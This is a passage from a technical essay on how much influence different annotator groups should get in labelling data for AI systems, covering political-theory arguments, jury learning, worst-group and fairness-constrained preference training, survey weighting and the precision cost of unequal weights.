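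Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject extra votes for knowledge when people's interests conflict, because knowing more gives nobody the right to represent other people's interests. They argue that experts should win influence by persuading others. They make an exception when everyone wants the same thing and people differ only in their information. This exception nearly fits the question of whether a phrase has a history as an insult, but not whether a chatbot may ever repeat the phrase in a joke, because some people want the joke and others would have to put up with it.

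Annotators usually work alone, so they cannot persuade each other, and giving minority members' votes more weight is a crude substitute for that persuasion. A developer could instead ask minority members to explain the phrase, show the explanation to every annotator, and then count all the votes equally.

### Groups that would lose every vote

Losing a vote is easier to accept if you have a fair chance of winning the next one. A minority that disagrees with the majority on every question has no such chance. Brighouse and Fleurbaey see this as one reason for institutions such as judicial review and second chambers of parliament, and they think weighting votes by each person's stake in the decision would protect minorities more directly.

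Angell and Huseby give an example with three people and three proposals. Each person supports a different proposal, which matters enormously to them, and opposes the other two, which matter very little to them. With equal votes, each proposal fails 2 to 1, so everyone loses the vote they care about most. If votes are weighted by stakes, each person has more than half the influence on the proposal they support, so all three pass.

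This works because the three people care about different things. Suppose instead that a minority and a majority vote as blocs on 100 questions, always on opposite sides and always with the same amount at stake per person. The minority loses all 100 votes if it has 49% of the influence and wins all 100 if it has 51%, so no fixed weight lets each side win some of the votes.

A minority that is 5% of the population could reasonably expect to get its way on about five of the 100 questions. The developer could achieve this without an influence factor above 1 by drawing one annotator at random from a representative pool to decide each question. The complaint is therefore a stronger objection to majority voting than to weighting groups by their population shares.

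Another alternative is averaging, which *Democracy beyond majoritarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, favours because every member of a parliament then has some effect on the outcome. Averaging could work for a question such as how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 1 to 10, but not for a yes-or-no choice such as whether it should tell a particular joke. Reward models average people's choices in a sense, but training then pushes the language model towards whichever answer has the higher reward, so a group that is consistently in the minority can still lose every time.

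### Equal standing for groups

Some people hold that a group deserves a voice as a group, whatever its size. Applied strictly, this would give the minority 50% of the influence in a population of two groups, and each of the European Union's 27 member states 3.7% of the seats in the European Parliament. The EU uses a compromise between equal shares and population shares, called degressive proportionality. Under the European Council's (2023) definition, a more populous state has a claim to more seats, but each of its members of parliament represents more citizens. No state may have fewer than 6 seats or more than 96.

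The table shows influence factors for five states in the 2024–2029 parliament, calculated from population figures in Pukelsheim and Grimmett's briefing *Power Compromise* (2024).

| State | Population share (P) | Seat share (Q) | Influence factor (Q/P) | Factor if all states were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.6% | 13.3% | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Poland | 8.4% | 7.4% | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Sweden | 2.4% | 2.9% | 1.24 | 1.57 |
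| Ireland | 1.1% | 1.9% | 1.72 | 3.28 |
| Malta | 0.12% | 0.83% | 7.16 | 31.8 |

A vote in Malta can have almost ten times the impact of a vote in Germany in European Parliament elections (Müller, 2024, *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP*). The five largest states have 66% of the people and 51% of the seats. In 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court objected that a narrow majority in the Parliament might not represent a majority of EU citizens, and concluded that the EU could not become a full parliamentary democracy.

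Degressive proportionality doesn't determine these exact numbers, but Pukelsheim and Grimmett propose a formula that comes close to them. It first gives every state four seats. It then raises each state's population to the power 0.8095, which shrinks large populations more than small ones, and adds one seat for every 28,321 of the resulting units. Malta's 520,971 people become 42,439 units, worth 1.5 seats, so its total of 5.5 rounds up to 6. Germany's total of 95.04 rounds up to 96. The formula makes a political bargain consistent but doesn't show why the bargain is fair. Pukelsheim and Grimmett chose the power so that the largest state would get exactly 96 seats, and they concede that the units have no clear meaning.

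A developer could borrow the idea of base seats. The four seats per state come to 108 of the 720, or 15%. If the developer divided 15% of the influence equally between the two groups and the rest by population, the minority would get 7.5% + 4.25%, or about 12% of the total.

In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) arrive at a similar pattern without giving groups any standing of their own. They ask how much weight delegates from groups of different sizes should have if every individual is to have equal influence. If people's preferences are independent, a delegate's weight should be proportional to the square root of the group's size, so a group four times as large gets twice the weight. In the classic argument for this rule, the chance that one voter tips a group of $n$ people is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a delegate's weight of $\sqrt{n}$ cancels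 that. But Kurz and colleagues find that when opinions divide along group lines, proportionality to group size soon becomes the fair rule. The square-root rule therefore loses its justification where a lasting minority would most want extra weight. The rule also applies only if a developer first reduces each group to a single verdict, which is unnecessary when the developer can average individual annotators.

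Müller notes that some scholars also defend the small states' extra seats by appealing to the equality of states, but critics answer that the Parliament works mainly through party groups that cross national borders. He finds more merit in the argument that members link national debates to European ones. On this view, a small state needs several seats for all its main parties to take part, since one Maltese member could hardly speak for both the government and the opposition.

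That is a good reason to want several people from each group, but not necessarily to give them more votes. In a parliament, a group with more members also gets more votes because each member has one. A developer can avoid this by oversampling the minority and then weighting its responses back down, as Pew did with Hispanic respondents. Müller proposes something comparable for the EU. Small states would keep their extra seats, and another 75 to 100 seats would go to candidates on EU-wide lists, allocated so that each European party's share of all seats matched its share of the vote.

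### Priority to the people served worst

An AI system can work well on average but badly for some people. One response is to give those people more influence until the system serves them better. The function $f$ in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem can provide this extra influence. If $f$ is the square root, a rise in wellbeing from 1 to 4 counts as 1 unit, and so does a rise from 81 to 100. The two people therefore have equal weights, although the first gains 3 points of wellbeing and the second gains 19. A group's share of influence depends on the choice of $f$ and falls as the group's position improves, so the argument does not support a fixed share.

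Some systems do serve some social groups worse than others. In *Centering the Margins*, Raman, Fleisig and Klein (2023) tested three programs for detecting toxic or hateful comments on about 20,600 comments from news sites. They used a statistical method to find the 5% that mentioned the most unusual demographic groups or combinations of groups. The average squared error on these comments was up to 70.4% higher than on the rest. Newer systems may do better, so the direction of the gap is more informative than its size.

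It is much less clear that too little influence is the cause. Raman and colleagues selected comments according to which people the comments mentioned, not who had labelled them, and one of their explanations is that a program has seen few such comments. Giving more weight to the few available labels would not supply the missing examples, but collecting more comments about these groups might.

Angell and Huseby object on principle to building priority for the disadvantaged into votes. People disagree about what justice requires, and a developer who picks $f$ has decided how much disadvantage matters before anyone votes. They also doubt that the extra votes would always help, since a disadvantaged voter might support policies that leave him worse off and then receive even more votes at the next election.

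They also seem wrong to object that Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give two equally well-off people the same weight even if a decision mattered hugely to one and barely to the other. In the theorem, a person's weight is the difference between their situations under the two options, so someone the decision barely affects has a weight close to zero, however badly off they are.

### Mill's extra votes and the case for equality

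Most democracies give adult citizens equal votes, and many people regard that as a matter of principle. The paper *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* reports that political theorists widely see giving each person's opinion equal weight as the defining feature of democracy. It quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who based this on the equal worth of all human beings. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that equal respect leads to equal votes only when people have about the same at stake. They may be right in theory, but in practice equal votes avoid the need to judge whose life a decision affects more.

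The philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed giving every educated person several votes, because he thought educated people understood the issues better and judged them more impartially. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who recount the proposal, call it unacceptable. An educated voter may know more about economics without knowing what a labourer needs, or wanting to provide it. Officially ranking people's moral competence would also hurt those who ranked low. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would allow only distinctions that can be defended in public, such as a minimum voting age, and would treat everyone above the threshold alike.

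Mill's reasoning has the same form as the argument from knowledge, since in both cases one group gets extra votes because it supposedly judges better. Defenders of giving targeted groups more influence can answer that their claim is much narrower, because it concerns only remarks about the group, not politics in general, and that evidence could refute it. They can add that Mill's extra votes would have gone to people who already had more power than most. Those differences are real, but evidence that a group judges better has to come from something other than its own labels, and *ModelCitizens* doesn't provide such evidence so far.

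A developer who leaves an annotator pool unweighted out of respect for equality can unintentionally give graduates extra votes, as in Mill's scheme. In the earlier pool of 100 annotators, 60% had degrees, compared with 35% of the population, so graduates had an influence factor of 1.7 before anyone chose a weight.

Giving a group extra weight also assumes that its annotators represent the rest of the group. Suvarna and colleagues caution that a group's average hides the range of views inside it. Among the Jewish annotators they describe, 90% were men, so doubling those annotators' influence would mostly double the influence of Jewish men.

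Someone also has to decide the shares. For the European Parliament, the governments of the member states do this. The European Council adopted the current seat allocation in September 2023 by the required unanimous vote, so Germany agreed to its factor of 0.72. A draft report from a European Parliament committee in early 2024 notes that the Parliament had still not proposed a lasting method for allocating seats, despite repeated requests, and that the Council wants one by the end of 2026. Shares are hard to settle even with elected governments and decades of practice. Annotator groups have no governments to bargain for them, and a developer normally sets $Q$ alone.

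### When the reasons conflict

A developer who alone sets the shares can also choose which of the arguments to apply. The table compares five bases for the minority's influence, including its population share. It also covers questions about medication doses, on which minority members have the same stakes and knowledge as everyone else.

| Basis for the minority's influence | Share on insults | Share on doses | Result for the chatbot answer |
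|---|---|---|---|
| Population share | 5% | 5% | 32.5% |
| 15% divided equally, the rest by population | 12% | 12% | 36% |
| Knowledge (80% accurate on insults, others 60%) | 15% | 5% | 38% |
| Stakes (ten times as high on insults) | 34% | 5% | 47% |
| Equal standing of groups | 50% | 50% | 55% |

The argument from equal standing gives the minority half the influence over medication doses as well as insults, because a group's standing doesn't change with the subject. Stakes and knowledge do change, so arguments based on them support extra influence for the minority on insults but not on doses. One fixed weight per annotator can't satisfy both kinds of argument. Splitting the difference on doses, between 50% and the 5% that matches the minority's numbers, would give it 27.5%, which neither kind of argument supports.

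Stakes and knowledge can also favor different groups. People with a serious illness have the most at stake in a chatbot's advice about their medication, but pharmacists know more about the right dose. Giving patients the most influence over the dose could harm them, and they want the correct dose more than they want a say in it. Their stakes are a much better reason for giving them extra influence over whether the chatbot should speak bluntly about their chances of survival, a question on which pharmacists have no special expertise.

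Angell and Huseby discuss a proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca (2014) that tries to treat people equally while giving more influence to those with more at stake in a decision. Everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them. Suppose each person has 10 points, and minority members put 8 on insults and 2 on doses while everyone else does the reverse. The minority then has 17% of the influence on insults and 1.3% on doses.

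Angell and Huseby reject the fixed total. Under it, two people whom a decision affects equally could have different amounts of say in it merely because one has more power elsewhere. Angell and Huseby would set the weights separately for each decision, even if some people then had more votes in total than others. With annotators, a fixed total would disadvantage groups that face many kinds of abuse. If members of one group face abuse on ten topics and members of another on only one, the first group has on average a tenth as many points for each topic.

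## Methods that assign groups unequal influence

A developer can give a group a chosen share of influence by giving each of its annotators the weight $Q/S$. This sets the share before training and applies it to every question in the dataset. Jury learning lets the developer set the shares after training and change them from one question to the next. In worst-group training, an algorithm adjusts the shares while it trains the model, so the developer doesn't set them.

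### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed treating annotators as potential jurors. It used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. The 17,280 annotators had stated their gender, race, politics and other characteristics. If ratings of 1 or more count as toxic, annotators of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time.

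The researchers first trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate any comment, much as a film recommendation service predicts a viewer's rating from that viewer's past ratings and those of similar people. The model combines the comment's text, the groups the annotator belongs to, and what it has learned about that annotator. A recommendation service can usually also use other people's ratings of the film, but nobody has rated a new comment, so the model has to rely on the text instead.

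The developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, which normally has twelve seats. A seat can require one characteristic or several, so the developer might ask for six women and six men, or reserve a seat for a Black woman. The software draws many juries at random from the annotators who fit the seats, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of these averages, which limits the effect of a few unusual juries or badly predicted jurors. The software also shows how many juries would have decided the other way.

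In the running example, 80% of a minority and 30% of the majority call a chatbot answer harmful. With $m$ minority members on a jury of twelve, the expected share of "harmful" votes is

$$\frac{0.8m + 0.3(12-m)}{12}$$

This is 34% with one minority seat, 47% with four, 51% with five and 55% with six. A developer who averages over many juries and blocks answers at 50% would therefore need five minority seats. A jury of twelve can also assign influence only in steps of 8.3%, so a minority that is 5% of the population gets either no influence or an influence factor of about 1.7. One seat on a jury of twenty would match its population share exactly.

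Because the model predicts every annotator's ratings, a developer can change the jury without retraining. Gordon and colleagues describe a jury with six permanent seats and six that go to women if the comment contains "#metoo" and to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". A developer could use the same method to give a minority half the seats on questions about insults and no extra seats on questions about medication doses.

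The software can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. When the example jury has six minority seats, giving two of them to the majority would be enough. This shows how much a decision depends on the jury's composition, but a developer could also use it to find a jury that gives the verdict they want.

The method depends on accurate predictions. On the five-point scale, the jury model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. A version given the annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from identifying the individual annotator, and two jurors who fit the same seat may judge very differently. The jurors never see the comment, so a platform that says a diverse jury approved its decision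 is describing a prediction of their judgments. Gordon and colleagues warn that platforms could use such juries to avoid blame for their own choices.

### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit, to design a jury for an imaginary platform. The researchers could analyse 16 of the juries. The dataset's annotators were 74% White. The moderators' juries were about 75% non-White, 2.9 times the dataset's share, and had 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. The non-binary figure is so high partly because a single seat gives a group 8.3% of the jury.

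Both figures compare the jury with the pool, so they are values of $Q/S$ and don't show how much of the change was a correction. If 40% of the platform's users were non-White, the 2.9 would be the product of a correction factor of about 1.5 and an influence factor of about 1.9. If 75% were non-White, the whole change would be a correction. The platform had no real users, so nobody can calculate the split.

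The moderators' explanations suggest they had both purposes in mind. Thirteen mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. To explain why some groups had more say, seven cited relevant experience or knowledge, which resembles the argument from knowledge, and six cited a history of harm or marginalisation, which resembles the argument from disadvantage. Three considered whether a group was likely to label as toxic what other groups find toxic, which comes close to choosing jurors by the verdict they are expected to give.

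On average, 13.6% of the verdicts from the moderators' juries differed from those of a standard classifier. Annotators disagreed more often on the comments whose classification changed (46.4% of the time) than on the others (37.2%). But the 13.6% probably overstates the effect of the juries' composition, because the standard classifier was a different and less accurate model. Even at predicting the average rating of ten annotators from the original pool, its average error was 0.41, compared with 0.27 for the jury model. A fairer test would use the jury model to compare the moderators' juries with juries drawn at random from the whole pool.

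### Letting the training set the weights

Worst-group training tries to make the model as good as possible for whichever group it serves worst. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$'s judgments for a model with settings $\theta$, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\theta)$$

where the weights $\alpha_g$ can't be negative and add up to 1. For any given model, the sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. In practice the algorithm shifts the weight gradually. After each round it applies the update

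$$\alpha_g \;\leftarrow\; \frac{\alpha_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h \alpha_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

which raises the weight of groups with high losses and lowers the others. The number $\eta$ controls how fast the weights move. The algorithm then improves the model using the new weights, and repeats.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to preference data. Its algorithm draws one comparison at a time and multiplies the loss by $\alpha_g N / N_g$, where $N_g$ is the number of comparisons from the group and $N$ is the total. Since $N_g/N$ is the group's share of the data, this is the weight $Q/S$ with $Q$ replaced by $\alpha_g$, which the algorithm learns during training.

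### Which weights come out?

Suppose the model has to give one number, $q$, for the proportion of people who would call the chatbot answer harmful. The developer could choose $q$ to minimize the larger of two squared distances, $(q-0.3)^2$ for the majority and $(q-0.8)^2$ for the minority. This gives 55%, halfway between the two groups' rates, as equal influence would. The sizes of the groups don't matter, so a minority of 5% and a minority of 0.5% would both get half the influence.

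A training program, however, normally works with individual labels and doesn't know the groups' true rates. If "harmful" counts as 1 and "not harmful" as 0, the average squared error for a group in which a proportion $p$ says "harmful" is

$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term is noise that remains even if the model predicts the group's rate perfectly, because the group's members disagree with each other. It is larger for the majority (0.21) than for the minority (0.16). The larger of the two errors is now smallest at $q$ = 50%, where both are 0.25. As before, a result of 50% means that the minority has 40% of the influence.

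The update reaches the same figure. Starting from equal weights, the model predicts 55%, and the errors are 0.2725 for the majority and 0.2225 for the minority. The majority's error is higher, so its weight rises. With $\eta$ at 10 and the model refitted after every update, the minority's weight goes from 50% to 37.8%, then to 40.4%, and settles at 40%. For a minority that is 5% of the population, this is an influence factor of 8 that nobody chose.

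A prediction of 50% has an error of 0.25 on every label, whether yes or no. If most of one group says yes and most of the other says no, moving away from 50% in either direction increases one group's error, so the worst group's error is lowest at exactly 50%. The logarithmic loss that developers use for reward models and DPO has the same property. If the groups' majorities disagree on a single pair of answers, worst-group training would give both answers the same reward, which leaves the disagreement unresolved.

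The implied weights vary widely with the groups' opinions:

| Majority who say "harmful" | Minority who say "harmful" | Result | Minority's share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 45% | 80% | 50% | 14% |
| 30% | 55% | 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

The more divided group gets more influence. In the fourth row, the minority gets no influence, even though the prediction is 30 points from the minority's rate, because the majority's internal disagreement keeps its error higher than the minority's. Careless annotation can also increase a group's influence. If a fifth of the majority's annotators in the first row clicked at random, the majority's rate would become 34% and its share of the influence would rise from 60% to 65%.

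In real training, one set of weights applies to many questions, and the algorithm compares each group's average loss over all of them. A group that is divided on most questions can therefore gain influence on every question, including those its members agree on.

One remedy is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss the model could achieve for that group on its own, and compare what remains. In the example, this removes the noise and brings the result back to 55%, or 55.5% with the logarithmic loss. The developer would have to estimate these lowest losses, for example by training a separate model for each group. Even then, the rule would produce the near-equal influence, and the developer would still have to justify it.

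### Results of worst-group training

Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they paired a country's most popular answer with another chosen at random, and trained the small language model Gemma-2B to prefer the popular one. Compared with ordinary training, worst-group training improved results for the worst-served country and reduced the differences between countries.

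The algorithm raised the weights of two countries that the model had served poorly from the start. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had supplied the most data. Worst-group training may therefore favour a large group over a small one if the large group is harder to learn. In a simulation with two groups of equal size, weighting each group by the inverse of its size changed nothing, but worst-group training still helped the worse-served group. Ramesh and colleagues report no significant advantage from worst-group training when groups are similar in both size and difficulty. They also acknowledge that the method can worsen average performance, and suggest a compromise between the average and the worst group.

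The prompts in the survey experiment named the country, so the model could learn one answer for Nigeria and another for Japan, although the countries still shared its limited capacity. The results therefore provide little evidence about cases like the chatbot example, in which the developer blocks the answer either for everyone or for no one.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, trained a separate reward model for each group. At every training step, their algorithm finds the group whose reward model gives the language model's answers the lowest average score and adjusts the language model to raise that score. If the groups are unknown, a sorting procedure can find them by assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retraining each reward model on its assigned annotators, and repeating. In one test, it sorted all the simulated annotators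 correctly after four rounds. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also works without group labels, but aims to give each group influence in proportion to its share of the population.

Chakraborty and colleagues first showed that a single reward model can predict a minority's preferences poorly. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70.4% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

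GPT-4 then compared the trained language models' answers with those of the original model in three tests. By the smaller group's standards, models trained on ten-to-one data won about 45% of the time. Models trained with equal numbers of annotators won between 52% and 54% of the time, and those trained with MaxMin-RLHF won between 56% and 60%. Equal numbers alone thus produced about half the improvement or more. The tests used only 50 prompts, so one or two answers could account for the smaller of the additional gains from MaxMin-RLHF.

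In a separate experiment, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive reviews. The minority could gain without the majority losing much because a review can be both short and positive, but no response can satisfy both groups when one wants a joke and the other wants a refusal.

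Another difficulty is that the rewards of different groups have no common zero. Adding 5 to every score from one group's reward model leaves its predicted choices unchanged, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores. But that group would then look much better off, and the algorithm might never select it. Developers therefore have to put the rewards on a common scale before comparing them, and the choice of scale affects the groups' influence. According to *MPO* (2025), MaxMin-RLHF mathematically generalises mixing the groups' rewards with fixed weights. A developer who uses MaxMin-RLHF still weights each group, but indirectly.

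### Giving groups different answers

Groups may not need shares of influence over a common answer if users can receive different ones. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) introduces a method for this called GLHF, which learns a mix of answers for each group and combines the mixes for people who belong to several groups. Unlike worst-group training, it measures success by comparing each group's satisfaction with the best that any single mix of answers could give that group. A group whose members disagree with each other therefore doesn't look badly served merely because no one answer could please them all.

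The researchers tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. For training, they turned each person's ratings into one simulated comparison, and they used other people's ratings to evaluate the results. They measured distortion, which is the satisfaction a group could get from its best single mix divided by the satisfaction it actually gets. A distortion of 1 is as good as that mix, and higher values are worse.

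For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with a standard method that serves everyone the same mix. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12. The standard method raised average satisfaction over random serving but lowered it for several groups. In a second test, which used ratings from a language model simulating different people, distortion for the worst-served group was 1.07 with GLHF and 1.36 with the standard method.

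GLHF needs data on each user's groups when it answers, and it suits private conversations better than public decisions. A chatbot can explain why the sky is blue in different ways to different people, but a platform that removes a public post normally removes it for everyone.

### Equal influence or equal accuracy?

Some developers want a model to predict every group's judgments equally well, which is different from giving every group equal influence. There is plausibly a need for this. *Reward Model Perspectives* reports that ranking demographic groups by how well a reward model matches their opinions gives a similar order across models, so a group that one model matches poorly tends to be matched poorly by others.

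Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, trained reward models under fairness constraints. Let $A_i$ be the average probability that the model gives to the answer an annotator in group $i$ actually preferred. Their simplest constraint, demographic parity, limits the gap between any two groups:

$$|A_i - A_j| \le \gamma$$

A second version, equalised odds, compares the groups separately on pairs the model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks wrongly. A third compares only people who share another characteristic that may legitimately matter, such as age. During training, the algorithm adds a penalty for every gap above the limit and keeps raising the penalty while the gap persists.

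The simplest constraint gives these results in the chatbot example. "Accuracy" is the average probability that the model assigns to an annotator's own label.

| Rule | Model's prediction | Majority's accuracy | Minority's accuracy | Minority's share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population shares | 32.5% | 57% | 39.5% | 5% |
| Accuracy gap of at most 10 points | 40% | 54% | 44% | 20% |
| Equal accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
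| Equal influence | 55% | 48% | 53% | 50% |

When groups disagree and the model can give only one answer, a limit on the accuracy gap between groups implies a share of influence for each. A developer who sets the limit at 10 points has given the minority four times the influence its size would give it, perhaps without noticing. Requiring equal accuracy makes the model no more accurate than a coin toss for either group.

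Accuracy can also become more equal across groups without any group gaining influence. In Gordon and colleagues' data, the standard classifier's average error was 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators. The jury model, which predicts each annotator's judgments separately, reduced these errors to 0.62 and 0.65 before any jurors were selected. Conversely, equal influence doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, because one group's judgments may be less consistent and so harder to predict.

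Choi and colleagues trained three small models on PRISM and tested them on questions that invite stereotyped answers. When the questions gave too little information to answer, the bias score of Gemma-2-2b fell from 14.7 to 6.8 under demographic parity, while its accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 63.2%. Bias on such questions also fell for the other two models. But the comparison was with the original language models, not with unconstrained reward models trained on the same data, so training on PRISM may explain part of the change. A model that avoids stereotypes may also still predict some groups' preferences better than others'.

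A cleaner comparison used census data on employment. Demographic parity reduced the gap between groups from 3.7 points to 0.7, and overall accuracy rose slightly, from 87.7% to 88.9%. But whether someone has a job is a matter of fact, so there was no disagreement between groups to settle. The chatbot example suggests that the drawbacks can be much greater when groups disagree.

### Correcting the pool and choosing the shares

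Giving a group a chosen share of influence doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample of that group. Suppose 16 of the 20 minority annotators in the running example are under forty, while the whole minority is split evenly between people under forty and older people. If 14 of the 16 younger annotators and 2 of the 4 older ones call the answer harmful, the minority rate is the example's 80%. Weighting the two age groups equally lowers it to 0.5 × 87.5% + 0.5 × 50%, or about 69%.

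A developer should therefore correct the make-up within each group first, and then set the shares between groups. For an annotator in cell $c$ of group $g$, the weight is

$$w_c = \frac{P_c}{S_c} \times \frac{Q_g}{P_g}$$

The first factor is the ordinary post-stratification weight, and the second is the group's influence factor. If the majority already has the right mix of ages, equal influence for the two groups gives these weights:

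| Annotators | Number | Correction factor | Influence factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, under forty | 16 | 1.56 | 10 | 15.6 |
| Minority, forty and over | 4 | 6.25 | 10 | 62.5 |
| Majority | 980 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Correcting for age lowers the combined result from 55% to 49.4%, so the developer no longer blocks the answer. The minority has half the influence either way, but without the correction, young people have most of that half.

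Doing the steps in the wrong order can change the chosen shares. Suppose the developer first gives each group half the influence and then matches the whole pool to the population's ages. Suppose also that 40% of the majority annotators are under forty, as in the majority population, and that most of the minority annotators are under forty. After the first step, people under forty have 60% of the influence but make up 40.5% of the population. Matching the ages reduces the weight of every annotator under forty, so the minority's share drops from 50% to about 42%. A developer who rakes should therefore match the margins separately within each group and keep each group's total fixed.

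Jury learning also needs corrections within groups. Reserving six of the twelve seats for minority members sets their share at half, but the software fills those seats at random from the minority annotators, four-fifths of whom are under forty. The developer can reserve three of the six seats for older members, or give annotators unequal chances of being drawn, much as the Soft Panel weighted people by their chance of selection. In worst-group training, the developer can apply the within-group corrections when calculating each group's average loss, before the algorithm adjusts $\alpha_g$.

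Developers should then publish both factors. Gordon and colleagues recommend disclosing the composition of any jury a platform uses and offering a public version of the software so that people can try other juries. The composition gives $Q$, and the developer should publish the population share $P$ beside it. For worst-group training, the developer has to publish the resulting weights as well as the rule, because the same rule could give a minority anything from no influence to all of it.

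Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, point out that toxicity detectors already depend on somebody's norms, partly through the demographics of their annotators, and ask developers to declare whose norms they use. Publishing the factors therefore doesn't impose a new decision on developers, even those who have never thought about influence. In the example, a full declaration would also show that four older minority members hold a quarter of the total influence. If one more of them had called the answer harmful, the result would have been 55.6%, and the developer would have blocked the answer.

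## What unequal weights cost in precision

With four different older minority annotators, the developer in the example could easily have reached the opposite decision. Statisticians measure this instability by the standard error, roughly how far a result would typically vary from one pool of annotators to the next. Unequal weights usually increase it because they make the result depend more on fewer people.

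### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted annotators who would give the same precision as the weighted pool. The usual formula, from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, assumes that annotators judge independently and that all their judgments have the same variance, $\sigma^2$.

The weighted average of the judgments $y_i$ is $\sum w_i y_i / \sum w_i$. The variances of independent quantities add up, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant. The variance of the weighted average is therefore

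$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

A plain average of $m$ judgments has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. The two are equal if $m$ is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Dividing the real number of annotators, $n$, by this figure gives the design effect:

$$\frac{n}{n_{\text{eff}}} = 1 + \text{CV}^2$$

CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Equal weights have a CV of zero and a design effect of 1. A design effect of 2 means the weights reduce precision as much as losing half the annotators would.

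In the pool of 980 majority and 20 minority annotators, the weights that match the population (0.969 and 2.5) add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to about 1,046. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000²/1,046, or 956. With the equal-influence weights of 0.51 and 25, the squares add up to about 12,755 and the effective sample size is 78, so the 1,000 annotators give an estimate only as precise as 78 equally weighted annotators would.

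If everyone in a group has the same weight, the shares are enough to calculate the design effect:

$$1 + \text{CV}^2 = \sum_g \frac{Q_g^2}{S_g}$$

A reader can therefore calculate the loss from a developer's published values of $S$ and $Q$. When the two groups have equal influence, the minority's term is 0.5²/0.02 = 12.5 and the majority's is 0.26, so nearly all the loss comes from giving half the influence to 2% of the pool.

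A high effective sample size doesn't mean that an estimate is accurate. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, examined a million records of fictitious Koreans released by the chip company NVIDIA. Matching the records to South Korea's population register by sex, age and province required weights between 0.874 and 1.235. The design effect was 1.0021, so weighting reduced the effective sample size by only about 2,100 records. Before weighting, one subgroup's share was off by 1.81 percentage points, which is the margin of error of a random survey of about 2,900 people. Weighting removed that mismatch with almost no loss of precision, but Song and Hong warn that results could still be wrong if the fictitious people of a given sex, age and province answer differently from the real ones.

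### Standard errors in the example

Kish's formula treats all annotators alike, but the developer also knows that 30% of the majority and 80% of the minority call the chatbot answer harmful. A formula for separate groups uses this information. If group $g$ has $n_g$ annotators, a proportion $p_g$ of whom say "harmful", the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_g Q_g^2\,\frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{n_g}}$$

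| How the developer combines the judgments | Design effect | Effective annotators | Result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 1,000 | 31% | 1.4 points |
| Population shares | 1.05 | 956 | 32.5% | 1.5 points |
| Equal influence | 12.8 | 78 | 55% | 4.5 points |

A 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error. The 95% interval for the population estimate is about 30% to 35%, well below the 50% at which the developer blocks the answer. The interval for the equal-influence estimate is 46% to 64%, which includes 50%, so even a developer who is sure that the two groups deserve equal influence can't tell from this pool whether to block the answer.

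Adding majority annotators would barely reduce the standard error of the equal-influence result. The 20 minority annotators account for 97% of the variance, so even with a million majority annotators the standard error would be almost 4.5 points. Correcting for age increases the error because the correction relies so heavily on the four older members. The age-corrected estimate is 49.4% with a standard error of 6.6 points, so the apparent change from blocking the answer to allowing it could easily be chance.

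Kish's formula gives a higher standard error for equal influence, 5.6 points instead of 4.5. The higher figure is the standard error of a plain sample of 78 people with a result of 55%. In a plain sample the number of minority members would vary, which would add to the error, while the weights fix the minority's share at exactly half.

These figures hold only if each group's annotators are a random sample of that group. Otherwise, the real uncertainty is larger and can't be calculated from the weights.

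### Recruiting for the shares

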